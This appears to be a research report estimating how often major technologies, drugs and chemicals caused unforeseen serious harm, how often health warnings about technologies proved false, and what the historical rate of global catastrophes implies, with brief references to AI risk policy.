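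## How often have major technologies done serious harm that nobody foresaw?

Of twenty of the twentieth century's greatest engineering achievements, about four did serious harm that nobody foresaw. The number rises to about seven if it includes harms that people warned about but were ignored. Both numbers depend on judgement, and the true rates could easily be half or double. The rate is much lower for single products. About a quarter of new drugs turn out to have a significant risk that nobody had established when they went on sale, but only about one in a thousand does serious harm as a result.

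### A numerator without a denominator

The usual list of unforeseen harms, from technologies such as lead, asbestos and CFCs, doesn't show how often such harms occur because it leaves out the number of comparable technologies. Seven cases would be a rate of 70 percent among ten technologies but 0.1 percent among 7,000.

A longer list of harms doesn't show how common they are unless we also know how many technologies were introduced. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) searched the world's literature and found 462 medicines that were withdrawn because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. That would be 92% of 500 medicines, but less than 1% of 50,000. Counts of removed drugs can also include some that were removed for reasons other than harm. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026)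 counts 166 drugs removed from the American market between 1955 and 2026, but regulators withdrew only 78 of them. Manufacturers dropped the other 88, often for commercial reasons. The maker of thiopental, an anaesthetic, stopped selling it because American prisons used it in executions.

The usual list is also incomplete because it can include only harms that somebody has traced to their cause. A product that slightly raises the rate of a common disease may never appear on it. A list made in 1960 would have left out leaded gasoline.

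Researchers can avoid both problems by starting with a set of technologies chosen without regard to harm, then looking up what happened to each one.

### New drugs

Drugs have the best records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each new one before anybody can sell it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had at least one new safety problem. The researchers counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label) and 59 safety communications (public notices about a new risk). The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

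Karen Lasser and her colleagues had made a similar count in 2002, but included only withdrawals and boxed warnings. Of 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, 56 (10.2 percent) got a boxed warning or were withdrawn, and 16 of those were withdrawn. Many of the drugs were still new, so the researchers used the timing of past warnings and withdrawals to estimate that 20 percent of drugs would get a boxed warning or be withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, but half of all the warnings and withdrawals took longer than seven years.

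*Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) reports that the FDA thought the analysis overstated the problem. The FDA had a point about severity, since a boxed warning may mean only that doctors should order regular blood tests. But a new warning shows that the trials before approval left an important question unanswered.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, found that by the end of 2024 the FDA had taken safety-related action on 130 (23.2 percent) of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Only 1.4 percent of the 560 left the market for safety reasons, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. The 23.2 percent rate is lower than Downing's partly because many of the drugs are more recent.

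It is hard to tell whether surprises are becoming rarer. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to order studies of drugs already on sale. Before the law took effect, 20.7 percent of drugs had a safety action in their first five years, compared with 14.4 percent afterwards, but Doernberg and colleagues could not rule out chance. A 1992 law was meant to speed up approvals. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 21.2 withdrawals or new boxed warnings per 100 drugs before that law and 26.7 after it, but could not show that the law caused the increase.

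The studies give better evidence about what makes unforeseen harm more likely. In Downing's study, drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, had 2.2 times the usual rate of later safety events. In Doernberg's study, drugs for rare diseases went much longer before their first safety action, probably because problems take longer to show up when few people take a drug. A product may therefore have a clean record only because few people have used it.

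Hardly any of these surprises reached the threshold for serious harm. California Healthline's *One in Ten Prescription Drugs Either Pulled from Market, Get Label Warning* reports that seven drugs approved since 1993 and later withdrawn may have contributed to a total of 1,002 deaths. Doctors report only a fraction of side effects, so the true number was probably higher, but it would have to be a hundred times higher to reach the threshold. The most likely exception is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Many of those patients survived, but Merck also sold the drug in dozens of other countries, so worldwide deaths may have come close to 100,000. The FDA approved roughly 1,100 new drugs between 1975 and 2019.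 If only Vioxx qualifies, the rate is about 0.1 percent.

That figure leaves out the deadliest drug disaster of the period. Prescription opioids were involved in nearly 280,000 American overdose deaths between 1999 and 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. None of these studies include OxyContin, the best known of these drugs, because they count only new active ingredients and OxyContin was a slow-release version of an old one. People had known for a century that opioids were addictive, so the disaster would not strictly count as a surprise. Still, its omission shows that a reasonable rule about what to count can exclude the most important case.

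The drug figures probably understate the rate for other products. Companies test a new drug on hundreds or thousands of people before they can sell it, and hardly any other technology goes through comparable testing.

### Industrial chemicals

Most industrial chemicals have been tested far less than drugs. *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (2020) combined 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions and found more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production or use. Many are no longer sold or are barely used. The European Environment Agency's *Chemical pollution* estimates that 100,000 chemicals are on the European market, of which about 22,600 were registered for use above one tonne a year.

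Very few chemicals face restrictions worldwide. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and travel long distances, began in 2001 with 12 entries and had added 22 more by October 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). The Montreal Protocol covers nearly 100 substances that deplete ozone and 18 that mainly warm the climate, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The two treaties list about 150 in total, or one in 670 of the chemicals on the European market and one in 2,300 of those on the inventories.

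These fractions are lower bounds, because nobody has looked closely at most of the rest. The European Environment Agency estimates that scientists have robust information on the hazards and exposures of about 500 chemicals, fairly good information on another 10,000, and hardly any on about 70,000. Companies have kept the identities of more than 50,000 chemicals on the worldwide inventories confidential, and up to 70,000 others are described too vaguely to identify.

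If all 150 restricted chemicals come from the 10,500 that scientists know fairly well, the rate among those is 1.4 percent. If the same rate applied to all 100,000, about 1,250 more would deserve restriction. That is probably too many, because scientists tend to study chemicals that people use in bulk or already suspect. The true rate should therefore lie between 0.15 and 1.4 percent, though it may change as research continues. The Stockholm Convention covered 22 persistent pollutants when Blepp, Groß and colleagues (2012) asked, in *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention*, how many more to expect. It now covers 34, and some of the new entries are whole families of compounds.

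Politics also keeps the number down. In 2025 the treaty's scientific committee considered a group of brominated dioxins, which form when people burn or recycle certain plastics. Up to 4,200 variants are possible, and there is no data for most of them. Most of the members who spoke wanted to go ahead because similar dioxins are already on the list. Members from India, China and the Maldives objected that the evidence was too thin, and the committee put off its decision. Another treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, requires exporters to get a country's consent before shipping listed chemicals there. Experts had nominated white asbestos for that list before the 2025 meeting, Pressenza reported, but governments added only two pesticides.

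A restriction shows that governments accept that a chemical is harmful, but not that the harm was unforeseen or met this report's threshold for seriousness. DDT, lead compounds and CFCs certainly did large-scale damage. For many other listed substances, nobody has estimated the harm.

### Twenty great achievements

Drugs and chemicals are not much like electricity or the internet. The best way to estimate a rate for major technologies is to use a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose. In February 2000, the US National Academy of Engineering published a list of the twenty greatest engineering achievements of the twentieth century. Professional societies submitted 105 nominations, and a committee chose and ranked the top twenty. The main criterion was how much each achievement had improved the quality of life (Wulf 2000, *Great Achievements and Grand Challenges*).

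The table below is this report's own count. It uses four rules.

- The harm can come from anything the technology normally relied on, including its fuel.
- Where a technology did several serious harms, the table shows the one that people least expected.
- If several technologies share a harm, it goes to the one that contributed most. Otherwise global warming would appear in five rows.
- The date in brackets is roughly when the harmful part of the technology came into wide use.

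| Achievement | Least expected large harm | Serious? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | Warming from coal-fired power stations | Yes | B (1925) |
| Automobile | Heart and lung disease from exhaust | Yes | B or D (1925) |
| Airplane | Bombing of cities | Yes | D (1935) |
| Water supply and distribution | Arsenic from tube wells | Doubtful | B (1980) |
| Electronics | None found | No | – |
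| Radio and television | Disease from long hours of sitting | Doubtful | B (1955) |
| Agricultural mechanization | Soil loss in the Dust Bowl | Doubtful | C (1930) |
| Computers | None found | No | – |
| Telephone | Crashes by drivers using mobile phones | Doubtful | C (1995) |
| Air conditioning and refrigeration | Ozone loss and warming from CFCs | Yes | A (1950) |
| Highways | None beyond those of cars | No | – |
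| Spacecraft | None found | No | – |
| Internet | Depression and anxiety from social media | Doubtful | B (2008) |
| Imaging | Cancer from CT scans | Doubtful | D (1985) |
| Household appliances | None found | No | – |
| Health technologies | Resistance to antibiotics | Yes | C (1945) |
| Petroleum and petrochemicals | IQ loss from leaded gasoline | Yes | B or C (1925) |
| Laser and fiber optics | None found | No | – |
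| Nuclear technologies | Atomic bombing | Yes | D (1945) |
| High-performance materials | Disease from PFAS | Doubtful | B or C (1960) |

Electrification is coded B because of carbon dioxide, not smoke. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. Those deaths would pass the threshold, but the harm was not unforeseen, because city dwellers had complained about coal smoke for centuries. Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the climate, but this does not count as a warning because he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. A team led by Ana Vicedo-Cabrera attributed 37 percent of heat-related deaths across 43 countries between 1991 and 2018 to warming from human activity.

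Car exhaust is harder to grade. Susan Anenberg and her colleagues estimated that exhaust from transport killed 385,000 people in 2015, and that diesel road vehicles caused nearly half of those deaths. In the 1920s everybody knew that exhaust was poisonous in a closed garage, which is an argument for D. But until about 1950 nobody knew that sunlight turns exhaust into smog over a whole city, and nobody had studied how breathing diluted fumes for decades affects the heart.

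Antibiotics are a clear C. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that underdosing would breed resistant bacteria, and resistance killed about 1.27 million people in 2019. Nuclear technologies get a D because the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki did what their makers intended. The academy was thinking of electric power, which would not qualify on its own. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses an estimate that the worst accident at a nuclear power station, at Chernobyl, will kill about 4,000 people.

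It is unclear whether village wells belong in the entry on water supply. In the 1970s and 1980s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh encouraged villagers to drill millions of tube wells, because ponds and rivers spread cholera and dysentery. Nobody tested the groundwater for arsenic, although laboratories could have done so. Sara Flanagan and her colleagues estimated in 2012 that arsenic was killing about 43,000 Bangladeshis a year. This harm is serious and clearly grade B, but it came from village hand pumps, and the academy was celebrating city waterworks.

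It is unclear how much harm television and telephones have caused. Jerry Morris showed in 1953 that London bus drivers, who sat all day, had more heart attacks than conductors, who climbed stairs. Somebody could have asked whether sitting in front of a television was also harmful, but the studies that eventually did were mostly correlational. Ivan Brown found in 1969, long before most drivers owned a mobile phone, that drivers talking on a telephone misjudged whether their car would fit through a gap. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of the deaths caused by drivers using phones.

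The next table gives the totals. The best guess is a rounded sum in which each doubtful case counts as its estimated probability of qualifying, between 20 and 60 percent. The internet, for instance, counts as 0.4 of a case in the strict sense, in line with the estimate for social media above.

| | Firm cases only | Best guess | Firm and doubtful cases | 95% interval around best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
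| Strict sense (A or B) | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) | 8–42% |
| Loose sense (A, B or C) | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) | 11 (55%) | 18–57% |

The interval shows how far the true rate could be from the best guess if the twenty were a random sample of major technologies. If we also allow for mistakes in the coding, the strict rate could be anywhere from 3 to 61 percent and the loose rate from 8 to 74 percent. So the count supports the second step in the argument from past surprises, that such cases were common among major technologies, fairly well, but it can't show that most major technologies were such cases.

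The list is not a random sample either. Physics Today's *Engineers Proclaim Top Achievements of 20th Century* quotes the academy describing the project as part of an effort to show the public "the importance and excitement of engineering". A committee with that aim would not have chosen cigarettes or asbestos, which makes the rate too low. On the other hand, every entry reached hundreds of millions of people, which gives it more chances to do harm on a large scale than a typical invention has. Some entries are also recent, and the lasting effects of the internet may take as long to appear as those of asbestos did.

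Hindsight also biases the coding. Anyone who looks for a large harm from each entry, knowing how things turned out, will find a candidate for most of them. The doubtful rows for television and telephones are there because somebody looked for such harms. The firm cases are less vulnerable to this bias because all of them were well known before the coding began.

William Wulf, the academy's president, expected surprises to become more common. In the same article that presents the list, he argues that engineers now build systems so complex that it is "impossible to predict all of their behaviors". He gives the example of his laptop, whose memory had more possible states than could have been checked since the Big Bang, even if every atom in the universe were a computer. He concludes that engineers know there will be unpredicted behaviour, some of it perhaps catastrophic, and must decide how to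 act responsibly without knowing what it will be. He may be right, but the count is not evidence either way. The unforeseen harms in the firm cases came from simple substances, such as carbon dioxide and CFCs, in places where nobody had thought to trace them. The table lists no serious harm from computers, the entry closest to the systems Wulf had in mind.

### What counts as one technology?

The rate depends on how the academy divided its list. The blog post *Greatest Engineering Achievements of the 20th Century* (2009) points out that radio and television, computers, the telephone and the internet could all be one entry, the global information infrastructure. That would leave seventeen entries and raise the strict best guess from about a fifth to about a quarter. Merging all the entries into one would raise the rate to 100 percent.

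Giving each component of a technology its own row would lower the rate, because the table would then have hundreds of rows but only a few more serious harms that nobody foresaw. For example, CFCs were one component of refrigeration, alongside compressors, thermostats, insulation and several other coolants, and tetraethyl lead was one additive in one petroleum product.

This also explains how 0.1 percent of drugs and 20 percent of major technologies can both be about right. Suppose a technology has *n* separate parts, and each has a probability *p* of doing serious harm that nobody foresees. If the parts are independent, the probability that at least one does so is:

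1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 percent, as it is for drugs, the chance of a serious surprise is 0.1 percent for a technology with one part, 18 percent for one with 200 parts, and 63 percent for one with 1,000 parts. Nobody knows how many parts a technology such as refrigeration really has, and the formula leaves out harms that come from parts in combination. But it shows why a technology that includes many substances, products and uses is likely to produce a surprise somewhere, even if each of them is quite safe.

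Another option is to count mechanisms of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in an old way. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits combustion gases that chemists understand. The paper argues that most of the successes in managing environmental risks since the 1970s involved familiar mechanisms. Counted this way, the nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances in the Montreal Protocol would be one surprise, and several of the academy's achievements would share a single surprise for warming. But nobody can list the mechanisms that have not been discovered yet, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate.

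The best unit depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to approve one new AI model is more like the FDA reviewing one new drug. For a government considering the effects of general-purpose AI as a whole over several decades, electrification is a closer comparison, and the rate of about one in five is the better starting point.

### Forecasts about the telephone

The count grades each technology on only one harm. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation paid for a more thorough approach called retrospective technology assessment, in which historians compare what people predicted about an old technology with what happened. The best-known result is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and his students gathered forecasts made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone,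 and 1940. The forecasts covered the telephone's effects on business, cities, farms, crime and much else.

Some of the forecasts were very good. In 1878, when most telephones were connected in pairs by a private wire, Bell described to investors a network in which a central office would connect homes, shops and factories, and would itself be connected to offices in other cities. Others were poor. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys.

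Pool concluded that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for. Bell and his partners knew what the telephone could do and had to work out how to make money from it. Preece knew as much about the engineering but misjudged the demand.

The telephone's effects on society were harder to predict, partly because they pushed in opposite directions. It let businesses move their factories out of city centres while managers stayed downtown. It also made skyscrapers practical, since a tall office building without telephones would have needed more lifts for messengers than it had room for. A forecaster who correctly foresaw only one of these effects would still have been wrong about how the telephone would change cities overall.

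Pool's study is encouraging about foresight in general, but it provides little evidence about foreseeing harm, because the telephone did no serious harm before 1940. The successful forecasters also had unusual power over the outcome. Bell's backers built the network he had described, which takes different skills from noticing an unwanted side effect.

Carnegie Mellon historian Joel Tarr led another of these assessments, on wastewater, which is a harder test. American cities began piping in water in the nineteenth century, and households used so much that their cesspools overflowed. The cities then built sewers that emptied into rivers where towns downstream got their drinking water. Many engineers believed that a river cleaned itself within a few miles. Typhoid rose in several of the downstream cities, and Pittsburgh had one of the country's highest typhoid death rates until it began filtering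 its water in 1908.

Some public health officials had objected to the sewers, so this case falls between B and C. It also makes the doubtful coding of water supply look slightly stronger. Wulf writes that typhoid and cholera killed tens of thousands of Americans a year in the early 1900s, and that engineers had almost eliminated both by the 1940s. He ranks water supply fourth for this reason, and it is a good one, although an earlier generation of engineers had caused some of those deaths.

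## How often were warnings about new technologies wrong?

The best available count, which covers 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971, found that about four in ten prominent health warnings about technology were wrong. A false alarm is a warning about a harm that later evidence shows was not real. A better-known study for the European Environment Agency found only four false alarms among 88 candidates, but it defined them narrowly. Looking only at asbestos, lead and CFCs makes it seem that people should heed every warning, because that list leaves out the warnings that were wrong.

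### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

When the agency was preparing its 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reported a wider search, first published in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Nearly a third came from a single list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent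 Times*, which acknowledges that some of the scares exaggerated a small but real risk.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Ordering more research did not count as acting. Most of the 88 cases failed at least one of these conditions.

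| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

### The four that remained

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. As far as experts knew, no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread, but the head of the Center for Disease Control thought that would be too slow. About 40 million people were vaccinated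 before officials suspended the programme that December. By then they had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of those patients had died. The epidemic never came. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

In 1977, after studies found that the artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, the United States began requiring a warning on products that contained it. The requirement lasted until 2000, by which time most scientists agreed that the mechanism in rats did not operate in people. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It was slow to approve other uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria, even though the World Health Organization concluded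 in 1981 that irradiated food was safe to eat. After southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, ruined much of the 1970 American harvest, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971, but the blight did far less damage that year.

Only two of these four, saccharin and food irradiation, were warnings about a technology. In the swine flu case, the technology was the remedy.

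### Are false alarms rare?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, but their data do not show this. They found that 4 of the 88 warnings critics had called false alarms met a strict definition of one, which is different from the share of all warnings that were wrong. If we count only the cases they class as either real or false, 4 of 32 were false, or 13 percent. Adding the 11 that regulators never acted on, and assuming they were all false, gives 15 of 43, or 35 percent. Adding the unsettled cases on the same assumption gives 47 of 75, or 63 percent. Neither of these last two figures is quite right, since one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused dangerous infections. But the result clearly depends on how we treat the cases that the definition excludes.

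The MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, shows why the first condition matters. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues suggested, based on 12 children, that it might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the group withdrew that interpretation in 2004. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so the case does not count as a regulatory false alarm. But parents did act on the warning, and the share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 to 80 percent. In 2012–13 a measles outbreak around Swansea in Wales, mostly among young people who had missed the vaccine, led to about 1,200 reported cases and one death. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network makes the same objection to the definition, and adds that "high confidence" is a subjective judgement.

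Some of the unsettled cases have since become clearer, with evidence supporting some warnings but not others. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Mad cow disease was also listed as unsettled, although its human form has killed more than 200 people.

The missed harms are also a biased sample. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes describe precautionary action, such as France's 1984 ban on TBT, a toxic paint for boats. The editors chose most of the others to illustrate late action. Comparing these cases with four false alarms from a list compiled differently can't show whether missed harms or false alarms are more common.

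Hansen and Tickner offer two explanations for finding so few false alarms. The first is that companies often call a warning false to protect a product, which is plausible given the history of leaded gasoline. The second is that courts and cost-benefit rules require regulators to have strong evidence before they act. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result, but it weakens the conclusion, because false alarms would become more common if regulators took precautions on weaker evidence.

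### The critics

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *But Is It True?* (1995) that many environmental scares rested on poor evidence. His examples included DDT, acid rain and global warming, all of which Hansen and Tickner class as real risks. He was wrong about global warming. He was partly right about acid rain, since a 1996 federal assessment found damage to sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States but not to most forests.

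The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the most direct attack on the study in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He argues that the researchers labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, and that in some cases they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The table gives him some support. It lists the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk, although food agencies consider it safe at normal levels and the best-supported complaint is mild, brief symptoms after large doses. Hansen and Tickner reply that any such sorting is partly subjective, and that they published their criteria so that others could repeat it.

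Wildavsky and others also argued that precaution stifles innovation. Hansen and Tickner answer that all four false alarms stimulated innovation. They say the swine flu programme, for example, led to a national system for tracking disease. This is a weak defence, because the government could have paid for that system without vaccinating 40 million people.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has a more basic objection. He argues that if precaution means avoiding every possible harm, it forbids regulation as well as inaction, because regulation has risks of its own. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle* likewise disputes the idea that over-regulation does little harm. Nitrites, for example, can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism. Todt and Lujan (2014) reply that the versions of the principle they studied rely on science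 and need not prevent action. Hansen and Tickner recommend comparing the alternatives before acting. American regulators did this with nitrites, cutting the amount in bacon and requiring an additive that blocks the carcinogens. Comparing alternatives answers Sunstein's logical point, but regulators can still misjudge the drawbacks of each option.

### A fairer count

To estimate how often warnings are wrong, we need a list made before anyone knew which warnings were right. Edward Lawless published one in 1977, in a book on public controversies about technology. The sociologist Allan Mazur later checked 31 of its cases against decades of further evidence. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. That means 42 percent were false, with a 95 percent interval of 26 to 59 percent if the cases were a random sample.

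Mazur's judgements are open to dispute too. Hansen and Tickner cite him for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms, but classify two of the seven, MSG and mercury in fish, as real risks. If they are right about both, the share of warnings on Mazur's list that were false falls to 11 of 31, or 35 percent. The list also covers only warnings that became public controversies about health, so it leaves out warnings in journals that drew little public attention and recurring panics about new media.

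Warnings from scientists reporting ordinary research at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning proved true. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* looked doubtful by Mazur's criteria, because she was writing as a journalist when the public had already heard several other alarms. He counts it as an important exception.

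### What false alarms cost

Even a warning that is probably false can be worth acting on. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm H if the warning is true, and that the probability of this is p. The precaution is worth taking if:

p × H > C

If 58 percent of warnings are right, as in Mazur's count, the harm has to be only about 1.7 times the cost of heeding a warning for doing so to be worthwhile. But people tend to underestimate that cost. Mazur includes needless fear and the loss of credibility that makes it harder for regulators to deal with the next hazard.

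Hansen and Tickner expect false alarms to be short-lived and their costs mainly economic. The swine flu alarm was over within a year, but the warning label on saccharin lasted 23 years. Nuclear power may be a much more expensive case. The risk analyst John Graham argues that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 ended the building of new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner blame economics for the end of construction, and point out that by late 1975 utilities had already postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine.

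They are right that the decline began before the accident, but fear could have done serious harm even if it caused only a small part of the decline. On the estimate given earlier, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004. If fear of accidents kept nuclear power from replacing a fifth of that coal for 25 years, it led to about 118,000 deaths at that rate. Chernobyl showed that the risk of accidents was real, so this warning would be more exaggerated than false.

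### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg called off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend several kinds of recombinant DNA research, and as far as anyone knows they all did. A conference at Asilomar in California ended the pause in February 1975. It recommended containment in proportion to the estimated danger and ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of funding.

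Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had by then done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Both had helped organise the Asilomar conference, but they accept that the colleagues who saw no risk were right. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the dangers were "close to non-existent".

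Recombinant DNA probably never posed the danger that researchers feared. If precaution explained the good safety record, accidents should have become more common as the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules from 1978 onwards, and there is no sign that they did. Scientists also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed. The lack of danger was lucky, because researchers in 1974 had almost no data, and Grace found no strong evidence that they should have known the risk was low.

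Grace is also unsure whether the precautions would have worked against a severe danger. A weakened strain of *E. coli*, meant to die outside the laboratory, turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. In her example, an organism that could destroy civilisation escapes about once a month, and halving the chance of escape would give the world only one more month.

The good record covers only accidents in experiments that people did. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and if the virus came from genetic engineering, the warnings of 1974 would look much more justified. Most American intelligence agencies judged in 2021, with low confidence, that the virus probably was not genetically engineered.

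Recombinant DNA research is missing from the list of 88, although it seems to meet both of Hansen and Tickner's conditions. It would be a fifth false alarm, but one that did little harm. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months, and the rules improved safety in laboratories that had been careless with microbes.

### Scoring lists of future hazards

A horizon scan is a list of possible developments that a panel draws up in advance, so later researchers can score it without choosing which old warnings to include. The ecologist William Sutherland has led one on nature conservation every year since 2009. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 26 experts each proposed a few little-known issues, 96 in all. The panel scored them for novelty and likely impact, discussed the top 35 and published 15. The Applied Ecologist's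 *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) puts the annual budget at £9,000 and says the most successful entries have been specific, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, revisited the 15 issues in the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gained widespread attention and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. This failure rate of three in 15 is hardly comparable with Mazur's 13 in 31, because some of the issues were opportunities, the reviewers partly measured attention in journals and the news, and the scanners were assessing their own work. Also, not all the issues were new, since Richard Thompson and his colleagues had described microplastics in the ocean in 2004.

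The 2026 team also looked back at six issues from the 2016 scan. One was artificial superintelligence, which the team says has developed rapidly, though the team's review deals mostly with how conservationists use ordinary AI. Another was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which an international agreement has prohibited since 2021. The team says nobody can tell whether listing an issue changed what happened to it. Listing probably made no difference in the Arctic case, because the five countries around that ocean had already agreed in 2015 to keep their fishing fleets out.

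Neither review reports how many important developments the panel failed to list, which is the number that matters most for surprises. A panel could be right about all 15 issues it listed and still miss the worst hazard of the decade.

### Warned or not, harmed or not

The table combines Mazur's count with the count of twenty engineering achievements in the previous section.

| | Harm was real | No real harm |
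|---|---|---|
| Somebody warned | 18 of Mazur's 31 warnings | 13 of Mazur's 31 warnings |
| Nobody warned | Total unknown; about 4 of 20 major technologies | Unknown |

The top row shows how often prominent warnings were right. Most of the missed harms in the European Environment Agency's case studies also belong in the top left cell. The agency's claim that false alarms are rare therefore means that correct warnings (top left) far outnumber false alarms (top right). In Mazur's count, the ratio is only 18 to 13.

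The share of harms that came with a warning can't be calculated from the left column, because its two numbers use different units and thresholds. Mazur counted any real threat to health, while the four technologies each did serious harm. The bottom right cell is probably by far the largest, since most products do no great harm and nobody predicts that they will, but there is no list of them. Data on drugs come closest to filling the bottom row, since 71 of the 222 drugs in the study described earlier had safety problems after approval, but nobody has checked how many of those problems a critic had predicted beforehand.

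## What does the absence of a technological global catastrophe show?

The absence of a technological global catastrophe shows that technologies rarely kill a large share of humanity by surprise, but it doesn't show how rarely. No modern invention has accidentally caused a disaster that killed 1 percent of the world's people within a decade. Estimates of the probability of such a disaster in the next century based on this record can range from less than one in a million to 90 percent, because they depend more on the starting assumptions than on the record.

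### Eleven fast catastrophes since 1500

The most useful count of past catastrophes is *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour (including slavery), and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Only 17 were fast catastrophes as defined earlier, killing at least 1 percent in under a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about two per century.

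Among catastrophes that kill at least 1 percent of humanity, those that kill ten times as large a share happen about a tenth as often, a pattern called Zipf's law. Catastrophes that kill 10 percent of humanity therefore happen about once every 500 years, which implies a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years.

Wikipedia's lists are probably missing many early events. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The rate drops sharply after about 1950. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines and five wars that each killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, compared with one of each in the second half. Steinhardt expects the improvement in food supply to last, but is less confident that the peace between great powers will.

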